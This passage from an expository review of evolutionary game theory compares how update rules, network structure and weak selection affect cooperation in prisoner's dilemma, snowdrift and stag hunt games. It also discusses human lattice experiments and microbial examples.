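3. This new cooperator raises the payoff of a cooperator behind it to 4.6. The next defector along the edge earns 4.4, so under best-neighbour imitation it switches. The defector after that then does the same, and cooperation spreads along the edge.

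The last step requires 6 + 2S > 4T, or 2T − S < 3. This condition holds in 25% of the prisoner's dilemma square, slightly more than the 22% where straight edges advance without help. For the b-and-c games, both conditions reduce to r < 1/3, so the mixture doesn't extend the range of costs at which cooperators can win. It helps mainly in games where T is low and S is strongly negative. When T is above 4/3, the hole can instead let defectors invade.

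The table gives the average share of cooperators over each game's square, with k = 8, synchronous updating and an equal start.

| Chance of using the replicator rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (best-neighbour imitation only) | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| 1 (replicator rule only) | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
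| Well-mixed population | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Roca and colleagues conclude that the benefits of best-neighbour imitation are more robust than they seemed. Results for the prisoner's dilemma strongly support this, since using best-neighbour imitation in only one update out of ten raises average cooperation from 0.04 to 0.15. The Moran rule can also replace the replicator rule, as can copying a random neighbour regardless of payoff, if players do this rarely. But the first two steps of the process depend on the second rule, so the process becomes extremely slow when players hardly ever use that rule.

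In the snowdrift game, by contrast, average cooperation falls as the replicator rule becomes more common, dropping below the well-mixed level somewhere between 10% and 50% use. The loss of cooperation that Hauert and Doebeli found therefore does not require everyone to follow this rule all the time.

### How robust the snowdrift result is

Doebeli and Hauert call their snowdrift finding "robust against changes in the neighbourhood size and update rules". The finding holds for different neighbourhoods, for synchronous and asynchronous updating, and for close variants of the replicator rule.

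The claim that spatial structure reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game is too broad, because the effect depends on the update rule. Under best-neighbour imitation, spatial structure increases cooperation over most of the range of ρ. According to Tomassini and colleagues, Hauert and Doebeli had already found this and reported it in their supplementary material. Under best response, cooperators survive in cases where the replicator rule eliminates them.

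Even probabilistic update rules can remove the loss of cooperation. In one version of Hauert's group game, the lattice had cut cooperation from a half to about a third. When he replaced copying with reproduction in proportion to payoff, cooperation rose above a half, whether birth or death came first. In that paper, published a year after the review, he describes the size of the spatial effect as quite sensitive to the update rule.

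The choice of rule should therefore depend on the population. Sysi-Aho and colleagues argue that copying in proportion to success suits evolution over generations, but that there is no reason to assume people make decisions this way. Best response requires a player to know the game and see what its neighbours do, but not what they earn, while imitation requires some information about others' success but no understanding of the game. A bacterium inherits its strategy and cannot work out a reply to its neighbours, so a copying rule is the natural model for the penicillin example. Best response better describes the choice of two drivers in a snowdrift, because each can see whether the other is shovelling.

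## What can be calculated when payoffs have little influence

Lattice models usually have to be simulated. But under weak selection, when payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom, a short calculation gives the effect of a network on all three games and shows why the update rule matters so much.

Theorists often write an individual's fitness as 1 − w + wπ, where π is its payoff from the game and w is the intensity of selection. At w = 1 fitness equals payoff, and as w approaches 0 everyone becomes almost equally likely to be copied. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, justify a small w by pointing out that fitness usually depends on many things besides the game under study. In the replicator equation for a well-mixed population, w changes only the speed of evolution, but on a network it can change the outcome.

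### Two speeds

If payoffs had no influence, a cooperator and a neighbouring defector would be equally likely to copy each other. The overall share of cooperators would have no tendency to rise or fall, but copying would still change how cooperators and defectors are arranged on the lattice. Weak selection adds a slow trend to the overall share, at a rate proportional to w, without slowing this rearrangement. The local arrangement therefore settles before the overall share changes much, so we can calculate it by treating that share as fixed.

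Pair approximation describes the local arrangement by q and s, the shares of cooperators among the neighbours of cooperators and of defectors. When a defector copies a neighbouring cooperator, it gains that cooperator as a partner of the same type and has, on average, (k − 1)s other cooperating neighbours. The number of cooperator pairs rises by 1 + (k − 1)s. When the cooperator copies the defector instead, (k − 1)q pairs disappear. Both events are equally likely, so the number of pairs settles when

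1 + (k − 1)s = (k − 1)q, which gives q − s = 1/(k − 1).

The difference q − s is the assortment. Under weak selection it is positive in every game and depends only on the number of neighbours, k. For k = 8 it is 1/7, even in snowdrift games where strong selection makes it negative.

### The network as a change of payoffs

The next step is to compare the payoffs of a cooperator and a defector who are neighbours and may copy each other. On average, k − 2 of each player's neighbours are like a random sample of the population. The other two are the opponent across the link and one extra neighbour of the player's own type. These two give the cooperator S + 1 and the defector T + 0, so the cooperator's lead is

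(k − 2)(f_C − f_D) + (1 + S − T),

where f_C and f_D are the average payoffs in a well-mixed population. Dividing by k − 2 shows that the network adds a constant to the payoff difference in the replicator equation:

Δ = (1 + S − T)/(k − 2).

A well-mixed population would gain the same constant if S became S + Δ and T became T − Δ. This is Ohtsuki and Nowak's result that a large random network in which everyone has k neighbours (k ≥ 3) behaves like a well-mixed population playing a slightly different game. The Δ above is for pairwise comparison, their name for the Fermi rule.

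Under death–birth updating, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty site with odds proportional to their fitness. The correction is then

Δ = (k + 1 + S − T)/[(k + 1)(k − 2)].

The Moran rule in the lattice studies differs slightly because the individual at the site also takes part in the draw. Ohtsuki and Nowak call this version imitation, for which Δ = [k + 3 + 3(S − T)]/[(k + 3)(k − 2)].

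Roca and colleagues quote these formulas with the labels "imitation" and "death–birth" swapped, so they name imitation, rather than death–birth, as the most favourable rule for cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma. Ohtsuki and Nowak's derivation supports the labels used here, and *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* gives the same formula for death–birth updating.

### The three games with eight neighbours

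The table applies the formulas to one snowdrift game, one stag hunt and the b-and-c prisoner's dilemmas. For comparison, the second row uses the assortment formula with a = 1/7 and leaves out competition between neighbours.

| k = 8 | Snowdrift game, ρ = 0.7: share of cooperators | Stag hunt, S = −0.65, T = 0.65: threshold share | Prisoner's dilemma: b/c needed for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
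| Well-mixed population | 0.30 | 0.65 | no value is enough |
| Assortment alone | 0.47 | 0.48 | above 7 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.23 | 0.70 | no value is enough |
| Imitation | 0.40 | 0.54 | above 10 |
| Death–birth | 0.44 | 0.51 | above 8 |

All the rules produce the same assortment, so the differences between the last three rows come from competition. In these examples, competition more than cancels the benefit of assortment under pairwise comparison, but removes only a small part of it under death–birth updating.

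In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than a defector does, which is worth b. But under pairwise comparison it competes with a defector it has just helped, and that help is also worth b. The two amounts cancel, so however large b is, the cooperator is worse off by kc, the cost of helping its k neighbours.

Under death–birth updating, the competitors are all neighbours of the empty site, but in a network without triangles they are not neighbours of each other. The cooperator's extra b is therefore no longer cancelled, so its lead is b − kc and cooperation spreads if b/c > k. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues derived this condition in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006). For k = 8, the condition is r < 1/7, so the game with b = 6 and c = 1 favours cooperators when each site has four neighbours but not when it has eight.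 Under imitation the condition is b/c > k + 2, because defectors next to cooperators get high payoffs and are more likely to keep their sites.

### Pairwise comparison and risk dominance

Under pairwise comparison, Δ is positive when 1 + S > T, the condition for cooperation to be risk-dominant. This is because the cooperator and the defector each have two neighbours that are not a random sample, one of which cooperates while the other defects. The network therefore adds a term that compares how the two strategies do against one cooperator and one defector, which is how Harsanyi and Selten defined risk dominance.

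The network multiplies the mixed point's distance from one half by k/(k − 2), which is 4/3 with eight neighbours and 2 with four. In the snowdrift game, whatever the number of neighbours, the network therefore helps cooperators if ρ is below 0.5, which corresponds to b/c > 3/2, and hurts them if ρ is above 0.5. With k = 8, everyone cooperates when ρ is below 1/8 and nobody does when it is above 7/8.

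In the stag hunt, the network raises a threshold that is above one half and lowers one that is below. Neither crosses one half, so a population that starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors ends in the same state as it would without the network. Under the replicator rule, by contrast, a lattice with k = 8 raised average cooperation over the stag hunt square from 0.50 to 0.83.

A snowdrift game and a stag hunt with the same T − S have the same Δ. In the snowdrift game with T = 1.7 and S = 0.3, the network lowers the share of cooperators from 0.30 to 0.23. In the stag hunt with T = 0.7 and S = −0.7, it raises the threshold from 0.70 to 0.77. The network thus hurts cooperators in both games. Under strong selection and the replicator rule, however, a lattice often helps them in the stag hunt while hurting them in the snowdrift game.

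Ohtsuki and Nowak consider their snowdrift result to agree qualitatively with Hauert and Doebeli's, although the loss of cooperation begins at ρ = 0.5 under weak selection and at about 0.15 in the simulations. Assortment accounts for much of this difference. With k = 8, assortment under weak selection is always 1/7, and cooperators need 2ρ/7 to offset competition, which exceeds 1/7 only when ρ is above 0.5. Under strong selection, payoffs affect who ends up next to whom, and assortment in the snowdrift game falls as the cost rises, so the loss begins at a lower ρ.

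### Death–birth updating

Under death–birth updating, Δ is positive throughout the part of the T–S plane that Roca and colleagues studied. In the snowdrift game with k = 8, the network raises the share of cooperators by 0.13 to 0.17 when ρ is above about 0.16, and everyone cooperates when ρ is lower. The network therefore increases cooperation at every cost ratio, and the well-known loss of cooperation in the snowdrift game does not occur.

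In the stag hunt, the threshold falls below one half whenever T − S < 9/7. This condition holds in about 74% of the stag hunt square, so cooperation wins there from an equal start, compared with 50% of the square in a well-mixed population. The effect is stronger in a smaller neighbourhood. If half a stag is worth 5 and a hare 3, the threshold falls from 0.60 in a well-mixed population to 0.54 with eight neighbours and 0.46 with four. Hunters who start evenly divided would therefore end up hunting stag with four neighbours but not with eight.

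The network can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into one of the other games. Ohtsuki and Nowak give two examples for k = 3:

- With R = 5, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 1, cooperators and defectors coexist in equal numbers, as in a snowdrift game.
- With R = 15, S = 0, T = 16 and P = 8, the starting share decides the outcome, as in a stag hunt, and the threshold is 5/7.

With eight neighbours such changes are less common. By the same formula, about three quarters of the prisoner's dilemma square still ends in full defection from any start, and only about 2% in full cooperation from any start.

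### Simulations with weaker and weaker selection

Roca and colleagues ran the Fermi rule on a lattice with k = 8 at three intensities of selection. At a straight edge between cooperators and defectors in the stag hunt with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, a cooperator earns 3.05 and the defector opposite earns 1.95. If the defector compares itself with that cooperator, it copies the cooperator almost every time at β = 10, 75% of the time at β = 1 and 53% of the time at β = 0.1. If the cooperator compares itself with the defector at β = 0.1, it copies the defector 47% of the time.

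At β = 10 the outcomes across the T–S plane were similar to those under the replicator rule. As β fell, they came much closer to those of a well-mixed population. The effect of the lattice also became more symmetric, helping or hurting cooperators similarly in snowdrift games and stag hunts with the same T − S. Both changes agree with the formula for pairwise comparison, although it was derived for random networks.

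Roca and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to how changes spread. When copying is nearly random, a local rise in the number of cooperators spreads through the population and has little influence on the neighbourhood where it began. Clusters therefore cannot build on their success, whereas in the stag hunt under strong selection they can.

These simulations support the conclusion that weak selection reduces the effect of a lattice, but only for pairwise comparison. The effect is small partly because of this update rule, for which the formula predicts no change in the stag hunt from an equal start. Death–birth updating would be a more demanding test, because the formula predicts that cooperators then win about 50% more stag hunts than in a well-mixed population.

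### What pair approximation leaves out

The derivation assumes that a player's neighbours have no connections with each other except through that player, which is strictly true only in an infinite network without loops. Large random networks come close because most of their loops are long. Lattices do not come close, since those with k = 6 and k = 8 contain many triangles and even the square lattice with k = 4 has loops of four sites.

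The errors can be large once selection is strong. Hauert, in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, compared pair approximation with simulations on a 100 × 100 lattice with k = 4, using a version of the replicator rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators died out when r exceeded about 0.076, so they needed a benefit about 14 times the cost. Pair approximation correctly predicted that the lattice would help but greatly overestimated how much. Fu and colleagues corrected for triangles at k = 8, but this improved the predictions only slightly. In the prisoner's dilemma, the corrected equations put the extinction threshold too low instead of too high.

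These two sets of simulations also show that the rule b/c > k does not hold under other conditions. With eight neighbours, Fu and colleagues found that cooperators needed a benefit of only about 6.7 times the cost. The larger neighbourhood therefore made cooperation easier under strong selection and the replicator rule, whereas under b/c > k the smaller one does.

The assumption of an infinite population matters too, because it removes chance. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) presents simulations of death–birth updating on a 100 × 100 lattice with S = 0 and T = 1.7. At a selection strength of 0.1, cooperators and defectors formed a lasting mixture. At 0.01, payoffs had almost no effect, and one strategy soon took over. The shares in the table above therefore apply only to populations so large that even weak selection outweighs chance.

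In smaller populations, theorists calculate the probability that cooperators take over. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) gives this probability for any starting arrangement. It equals the starting share of cooperators plus a small correction proportional to the strength of selection. Where sites differ, better-connected sites count for more in the starting share. A lattice that starts with 50% cooperators therefore ends in full cooperation in about half of all runs. When b/c exceeds k by enough, selection raises that figure slightly, but defectors still take over in many runs.

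### Exact results for finite lattices

Coalescent theory doesn't assume an infinite population or a network without loops, but it still assumes weak selection. It starts from a population in which payoffs have no influence. Every individual there has copied its strategy from a neighbour, who copied it from another, and so on. If we trace two individuals' strategies back in time, the two lines eventually meet in a common source. The expected time until they meet is called the coalescence time. When it is short, the two individuals are likely to share a strategy.

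Wang and colleagues divide the calculation into three steps. Theorists first use the update rule to derive a condition for cooperation to succeed, then insert the payoffs to find which coalescence times they need, and finally solve a system of linear equations for those times on the given network. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) did this for death–birth updating on any network.

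Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average coalescence times for two individuals separated by a random walk of one, two or three steps. In the b-and-c prisoner's dilemma, selection favours cooperation if

b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂.

Under death–birth updating, an individual's competitors are two steps away. Its neighbours, one step away, are more likely to share its strategy than its competitors' neighbours, which are three steps away. The left side measures how much a cooperator gains from this, and the right side measures how much it loses by cooperating when its competitors may not.

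On a lattice of N sites, the equations give t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N − 3 + N/k. The condition becomes

b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

For 10,000 sites and k = 8, the critical ratio is 8.01, almost exactly k. For 100 sites, it is 9.3 with k = 8 and 4.3 with k = 4. This explains a discrepancy between the rule b/c > k and the simulations by Ohtsuki and colleagues, who placed a single cooperator in small populations and ran each case a million times. Hauert describes the rule as an excellent predictor of such results but slightly optimistic, with larger errors on lattices with more neighbours.

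Under pairwise comparison, competitors are only one step apart, so the condition is b(t₂ − t₁) > ct₁. Some two-step walks return to their starting point, so t₂ is smaller than t₁ and the left side is negative. The condition therefore cannot be met on any finite lattice, however large the benefit.

The clustering coefficient appears in neither condition, so at weak selection a lattice full of triangles and a random network with hardly any have almost the same critical ratio in the b-and-c prisoner's dilemma. The same is true in the snowdrift game and the stag hunt if we consider only which strategy is more likely to take over from a single individual. Under death–birth updating, cooperation is more likely to take over if T − S is below 1.285 on a lattice of 10,000 sites with k = 8, or below 9/7 (1.286) on an infinite random network. The large advantage that triangles give cooperators in the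 stag hunt therefore depends on payoffs having a strong influence.

Triangles can matter for other questions even at weak selection. Wang and colleagues report that the exact critical values for games played in groups depend on the clustering coefficient, a dependence that pair approximation misses. More complicated payoffs can also require coalescence times for three individuals instead of two. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) reports that ranking two structures by their critical ratios does not settle which is better for cooperation.

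Computing power also limits what can be calculated for irregular networks. The equations involve every pair of individuals, and according to Wang and colleagues, those for a population of about 1,000 exceed a laptop's memory. The largest population they found in the literature had about 5,000 individuals, whereas a laptop can easily simulate a lattice of 160,000.

Strong selection is harder still to analyse, because the local arrangement of strategies then depends on payoffs. An exact calculation would have to follow every possible arrangement of the two strategies, and on a 100 × 100 lattice the number of arrangements has more than 3,000 digits. Wang and colleagues note that exact solutions exist only for special structures such as stars, in which one central individual is linked to all the others. Versions of pair approximation for strong selection are inexact and complicated to write down.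 They also ignore large-scale patterns, so the growing clusters of the stag hunt and the branches of the snowdrift game still have to be studied by simulation.

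## Experiments with people and microbes

A lattice simulation needs a rule for how players update their strategies, and the choice of rule can reverse the result. In experiments, volunteers decide for themselves. Researchers assign them to sites on a virtual lattice, pay them according to their scores, and compare groups whose neighbours stay the same with groups whose neighbours change every round.

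### Fixed and shuffled neighbours

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, had 400 students play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of 16, on a 4 × 4 lattice with k = 4. Two cooperators earned 30 cents each and two defectors 10 cents each. A defector earned 40 cents from a cooperator, who got nothing. These payoffs give a b-and-c game with b = 3c, or r = 0.5. In 15 groups, players kept the same neighbours for 25 rounds. In the other 10, everyone moved to a random position before each round. In both treatments, about 70% cooperated at the start and cooperation then declined, with no significant difference between the two. No stable clusters of cooperators formed.

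A group of 16 leaves little room for clusters. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) therefore used 169 people on a 13 × 13 lattice with k = 8, following Nowak and May's model as closely as possible. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents, a defector got 10 cents from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. After rescaling, T is about 1.43 and S is 0, which puts the game on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. Nowak's simulations at similar values of T ended with mostly cooperators.

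The volunteers played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with shuffled neighbours and 58 with a new set of fixed neighbours. Cooperation began above 50% and fell to a low, roughly constant level after about 25 rounds. It stayed near 20% while neighbours were shuffled. When neighbours were fixed again, it started at 32% but soon fell back. People evidently saw a point in cooperating with neighbours they would meet again.

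The largest of these experiments, reported in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012), had 1,229 participants. It placed 625 of them on a 25 × 25 lattice with k = 4 and the other 604 on a network where people had between 2 and 16 neighbours. The payoffs had the same ratios as in the 2010 experiment. Over 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% on both networks. Cooperation was already low when the 59 rounds with shuffled neighbours began.

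The same people had played the fixed rounds first, so experience may explain part of that low start. Traulsen and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate groups. Their control was not perfectly mixed either, because with only 16 players, any two met in 4 of 15 rounds on average.

### How people choose

In the first rounds of Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, 62% of choices matched best-neighbour imitation. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and showed that this figure is weak evidence of imitation. The highest earner in a neighbourhood was nearly always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason appeared to be copying. When the researchers moved players' sequences of choices to random places on the lattice, the choices matched the rule almost as often.

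People also often switched to a strategy that none of their neighbours was using, which researchers call exploration. Traulsen and colleagues found that defectors surrounded by defectors cooperated in the next round 25% of the time. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 28% of the time, though this figure comes from only 45 situations. Most models assume much lower rates. Traulsen and colleagues reproduced the observed decline in a simulation where players chose at random in 76% of decisions at first and in about 30% by the end, and otherwise imitated their best neighbour. With that much randomness, fixed and shuffled neighbours gave almost the same result, because clusters cannot last when their members keep switching strategy.

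Grujić and colleagues found a different pattern, which they named moody conditional cooperation, in their 2010 data. People who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated too. People who had just defected did not respond this way, and if anything cooperated less when their neighbours cooperated more. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues saw the same pattern on both of their networks, and found that neighbours' payoffs did not help predict anyone's next choice. *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* found the pattern in all three lattice experiments it covered, but no significant evidence for best-neighbour imitation or pairwise comparison.

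Moody conditional cooperators neither imitate their neighbours nor play the best response, which in the prisoner's dilemma is always to defect. Clusters don't protect cooperation among them as they do under best-neighbour imitation, because players on the edge react to the defectors they see and not to the high earnings of cooperators in the interior. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let people move around a partly empty grid. Clusters of cooperators formed and then dissolved within a few rounds, as those at the edges stopped tolerating exploitation.

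Payoffs can still matter. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) had 144 people play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, again in groups of 16 on a 4 × 4 lattice. Players in five groups saw their neighbours' actions and earnings, while those in the other four saw only the actions. When payoff gaps were large, players who could see them were more likely to switch to the strategy of a more successful neighbour. Grujić and Lenaerts interpret this as evidence of imitation but allow that it could be an emotional reaction to unequal earnings. Cooperation fell from about 50% to between 30% and 40% in both treatments.

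Larger laboratory groups would probably not show a benefit of the lattice either. In their 2012 reanalysis, Grujić and colleagues fitted three rules to the data: best-neighbour imitation with exploration, a version of the Fermi rule with exploration, and moody conditional cooperation. None of these rules made a lattice helpful in simulations, even with much larger populations. The players also behaved the same way whether their neighbours were fixed or shuffled.

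### When fixed neighbours helped

In 2014, Rand, Nowak and colleagues proposed in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* that most earlier experiments had used the wrong payoffs. The theory for weak selection and death–birth updating predicts that a network helps cooperators only if b/c > k, and most of the earlier games did not meet this condition.

Participants played on a ring, where each person's neighbours were the nearest one, two or three players on either side. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points. In the first experiment, 109 students played 50 rounds in sessions of about eight people. Each player had two neighbours (k = 2), and the benefit of cooperating was six times the cost (b/c = 6). Cooperation stayed high with fixed neighbours and declined with shuffled ones. The difference in the second half was narrowly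 significant (P = 0.039).

The second experiment was larger and tested the condition b/c > k directly. It had 1,163 online participants, in sessions of about 24 people and 15 rounds, and covered all nine combinations of k and b/c with values of 2, 4 and 6. Cooperation levelled off in the three combinations with b/c > k, taken together, and kept falling in the other six. When Rand and colleagues repeated the three b/c > k combinations with shuffled neighbours, cooperation declined. Assortment appeared only with fixed neighbours and b/c > k, and in those treatments defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

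To include games without a single b and c, Rand and colleagues use the ratio (T + R − S − P)/(T + P − R − S), which equals b/c when there is one. It is 5.67 for the payoffs of 7, 10 and 0. Comparing it with k is accurate only for large populations, though, and most of these groups were small. The exact condition for N players, (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), gives a stricter test:

| Experiment | Players per network | k | b/c or equivalent | Ratio needed | Did fixed neighbours raise cooperation? |
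|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7.0 | No |
| Grujić and colleagues, 2010 | 169 | 8 | 5.7 | 8.7 | Not lastingly |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | Not lastingly |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | about 8 | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | Yes (pooled) |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Yes (pooled) |
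| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7.0 | No shuffled groups |

Grujić and Lenaerts' result does not contradict the theory, because with 16 players they would have needed a b/c ratio of 7. They chose their payoffs to satisfy b/c > k, expected 45% to 60% cooperation, and concluded from the lower result that the condition may need revision. Traulsen and colleagues' payoffs fail even this simpler condition, because they give b/c = 3 with four neighbours. Hou, She and colleagues (2025) nevertheless state in *Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration* that Traulsen's and Rand's experiments both satisfied b/c > k and gave conflicting results under similar conditions.

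The lattice of 625 people is the only real exception in the table. Rand and colleagues object that it was a single run, and that its high-school students may have explored more than older participants. Exploration raises the ratio that cooperators need. In Rand and colleagues' own favourable treatments, cooperators with only cooperating neighbours defected 5.1% of the time, which the researchers calculate raises the required ratio for k = 4 from 4 to 4.99. A higher rate of exploration could make a ratio of 5.67 too low.

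This defence makes the condition harder to refute, because exploration varies with the game. In the treatments with b/c ≤ k, the same kind of defection occurred 14.1% of the time. If people explore more when cooperation is failing, high exploration may result from the failure as well as contribute to it.

In Hou and colleagues' model of how this could happen, players sometimes try the opposite strategy for a while and keep it if it earns a higher payoff than the old one did. A short trial of cooperation only lowers the player's payoff, but in a longer one neighbours have time to copy the cooperation, which benefits the player. As trials get longer, the b/c ratio needed for cooperation falls towards k, and exploration starts to favour cooperation.

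### What shuffling removes

Shuffling breaks up clusters, but it also stops people from meeting the same neighbours again and so from rewarding or punishing them. A difference between fixed and shuffled groups could therefore come from reciprocity and have little to do with the shape of the network.

Rand and colleagues reply that neighbours were also fixed when b/c ≤ k, and cooperation declined anyway. But a larger benefit and fewer neighbours should also make reciprocity easier. Rand and colleagues point out that when b/c > k, one cooperating neighbour covers the cost of cooperating with everyone. People who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would then produce the same threshold without imitating anyone.

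Li, Jusup and colleagues, in *Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments*, also found a benefit of fixed opponents. According to Hokkaido University's summary, *Is punishment as effective as we think?*, defectors prevailed over 50 rounds when opponents changed, while a cluster of cooperators survived when opponents stayed the same. This strengthens the case that fixed neighbours can help people cooperate, but does not show why.

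A better control would be permanent partners chosen at random, as in Cohen and colleagues' simulations. An experiment with the same b/c and k on a lattice, on a random network and with shuffled partners would separate the effect of geometry from the effect of meeting the same partners repeatedly.

### Testing the snowdrift game and the stag hunt

All of these experiments used a prisoner's dilemma or a game on its border with the snowdrift game, so none of them tests Hauert and Doebeli's prediction. A useful test would be a snowdrift game with ρ = 0.8 and k = 8, for example with payoffs of 10 cents each for mutual cooperation, 18 for a defector facing a cooperator, 2 for that cooperator and nothing for mutual defection. With these values, a lattice eliminates cooperators under the replicator rule but raises their share above the well-mixed 20% under best response. Exploration would keep some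 cooperators in any human group, so the experiment should measure whether cooperation is lower or higher with fixed neighbours than with shuffled ones.

The design of the comparison matters just as much for the stag hunt. Alessandra Cassar's 2007 study covered both coordination and cooperation on local, random and small-world networks (mostly local links with a few shortcuts). *Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks* (2023) reports that she found no significant difference in cooperation between the three. Her study had no shuffled groups, so it could not show whether fixed neighbours help.

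The stag hunt with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65 would be a good game to test with both fixed and shuffled neighbours. People in the prisoner's dilemma experiments usually began with 50% to 70% cooperation, close to this game's threshold of 65%. In the models, a population that starts at 50% ends in defection when neighbours are shuffled. On a lattice with k = 8, cooperators win under the replicator rule but lose ground along straight edges under best response. The experiment would therefore also show which rule is closer to people's behaviour in this game.

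### Microbes

Copying models suit microbes, which inherit their strategies, better than they suit people. But it is hard to tell which game microbes are playing, because researchers can rarely measure payoffs precisely enough to rank S and P.

In yeast, a well-known example, some cells make an enzyme that breaks down sugar outside the cell, and neighbouring cells that do not make it can use the products. In 2009, Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden analysed this interaction in well-mixed culture as a snowdrift game. Fu and colleagues judge that for yeast and other standard examples, the data either cannot distinguish the prisoner's dilemma from the snowdrift game or seem to fit the snowdrift game better.

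The game can also change during an experiment. Fu and colleagues cite work by Turner and Chao on phages, viruses that infect bacteria. In 1999 the phages appeared to be caught in a prisoner's dilemma and not cooperating. By 2003, Turner and Chao had found that selection changed the payoffs, turning the game into a snowdrift game.

Fu and colleagues propose identifying the game from the shape of cooperator clusters, which are compact in the prisoner's dilemma and branching in the snowdrift game. This avoids measuring payoffs, but it depends on the update rule. Under best-neighbour imitation, whole straight edges of cooperators advance in the snowdrift game too. Compact patches are also weak evidence for a prisoner's dilemma because cooperators also need clusters in snowdrift games with payoffs close to those of a prisoner's dilemma.

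Single cooperators that persist among defectors would be a clearer sign, since under the replicator rule they can do so only if S is positive. Researchers would have to follow such cells over time, because an isolated cooperator in a photograph of a colony may be about to disappear.

A simpler test is to add a few cooperators to a well-mixed culture of defectors. If the cooperators' share increases, S is greater than P. If a few defectors added to a well-mixed culture of cooperators also increase their share, T is greater than R, and the game is a snowdrift game. Growing the same two strains on a surface, where offspring stay near their parents, would then show whether spatial structure raises or lowers the share of cooperators compared with the mixed culture.
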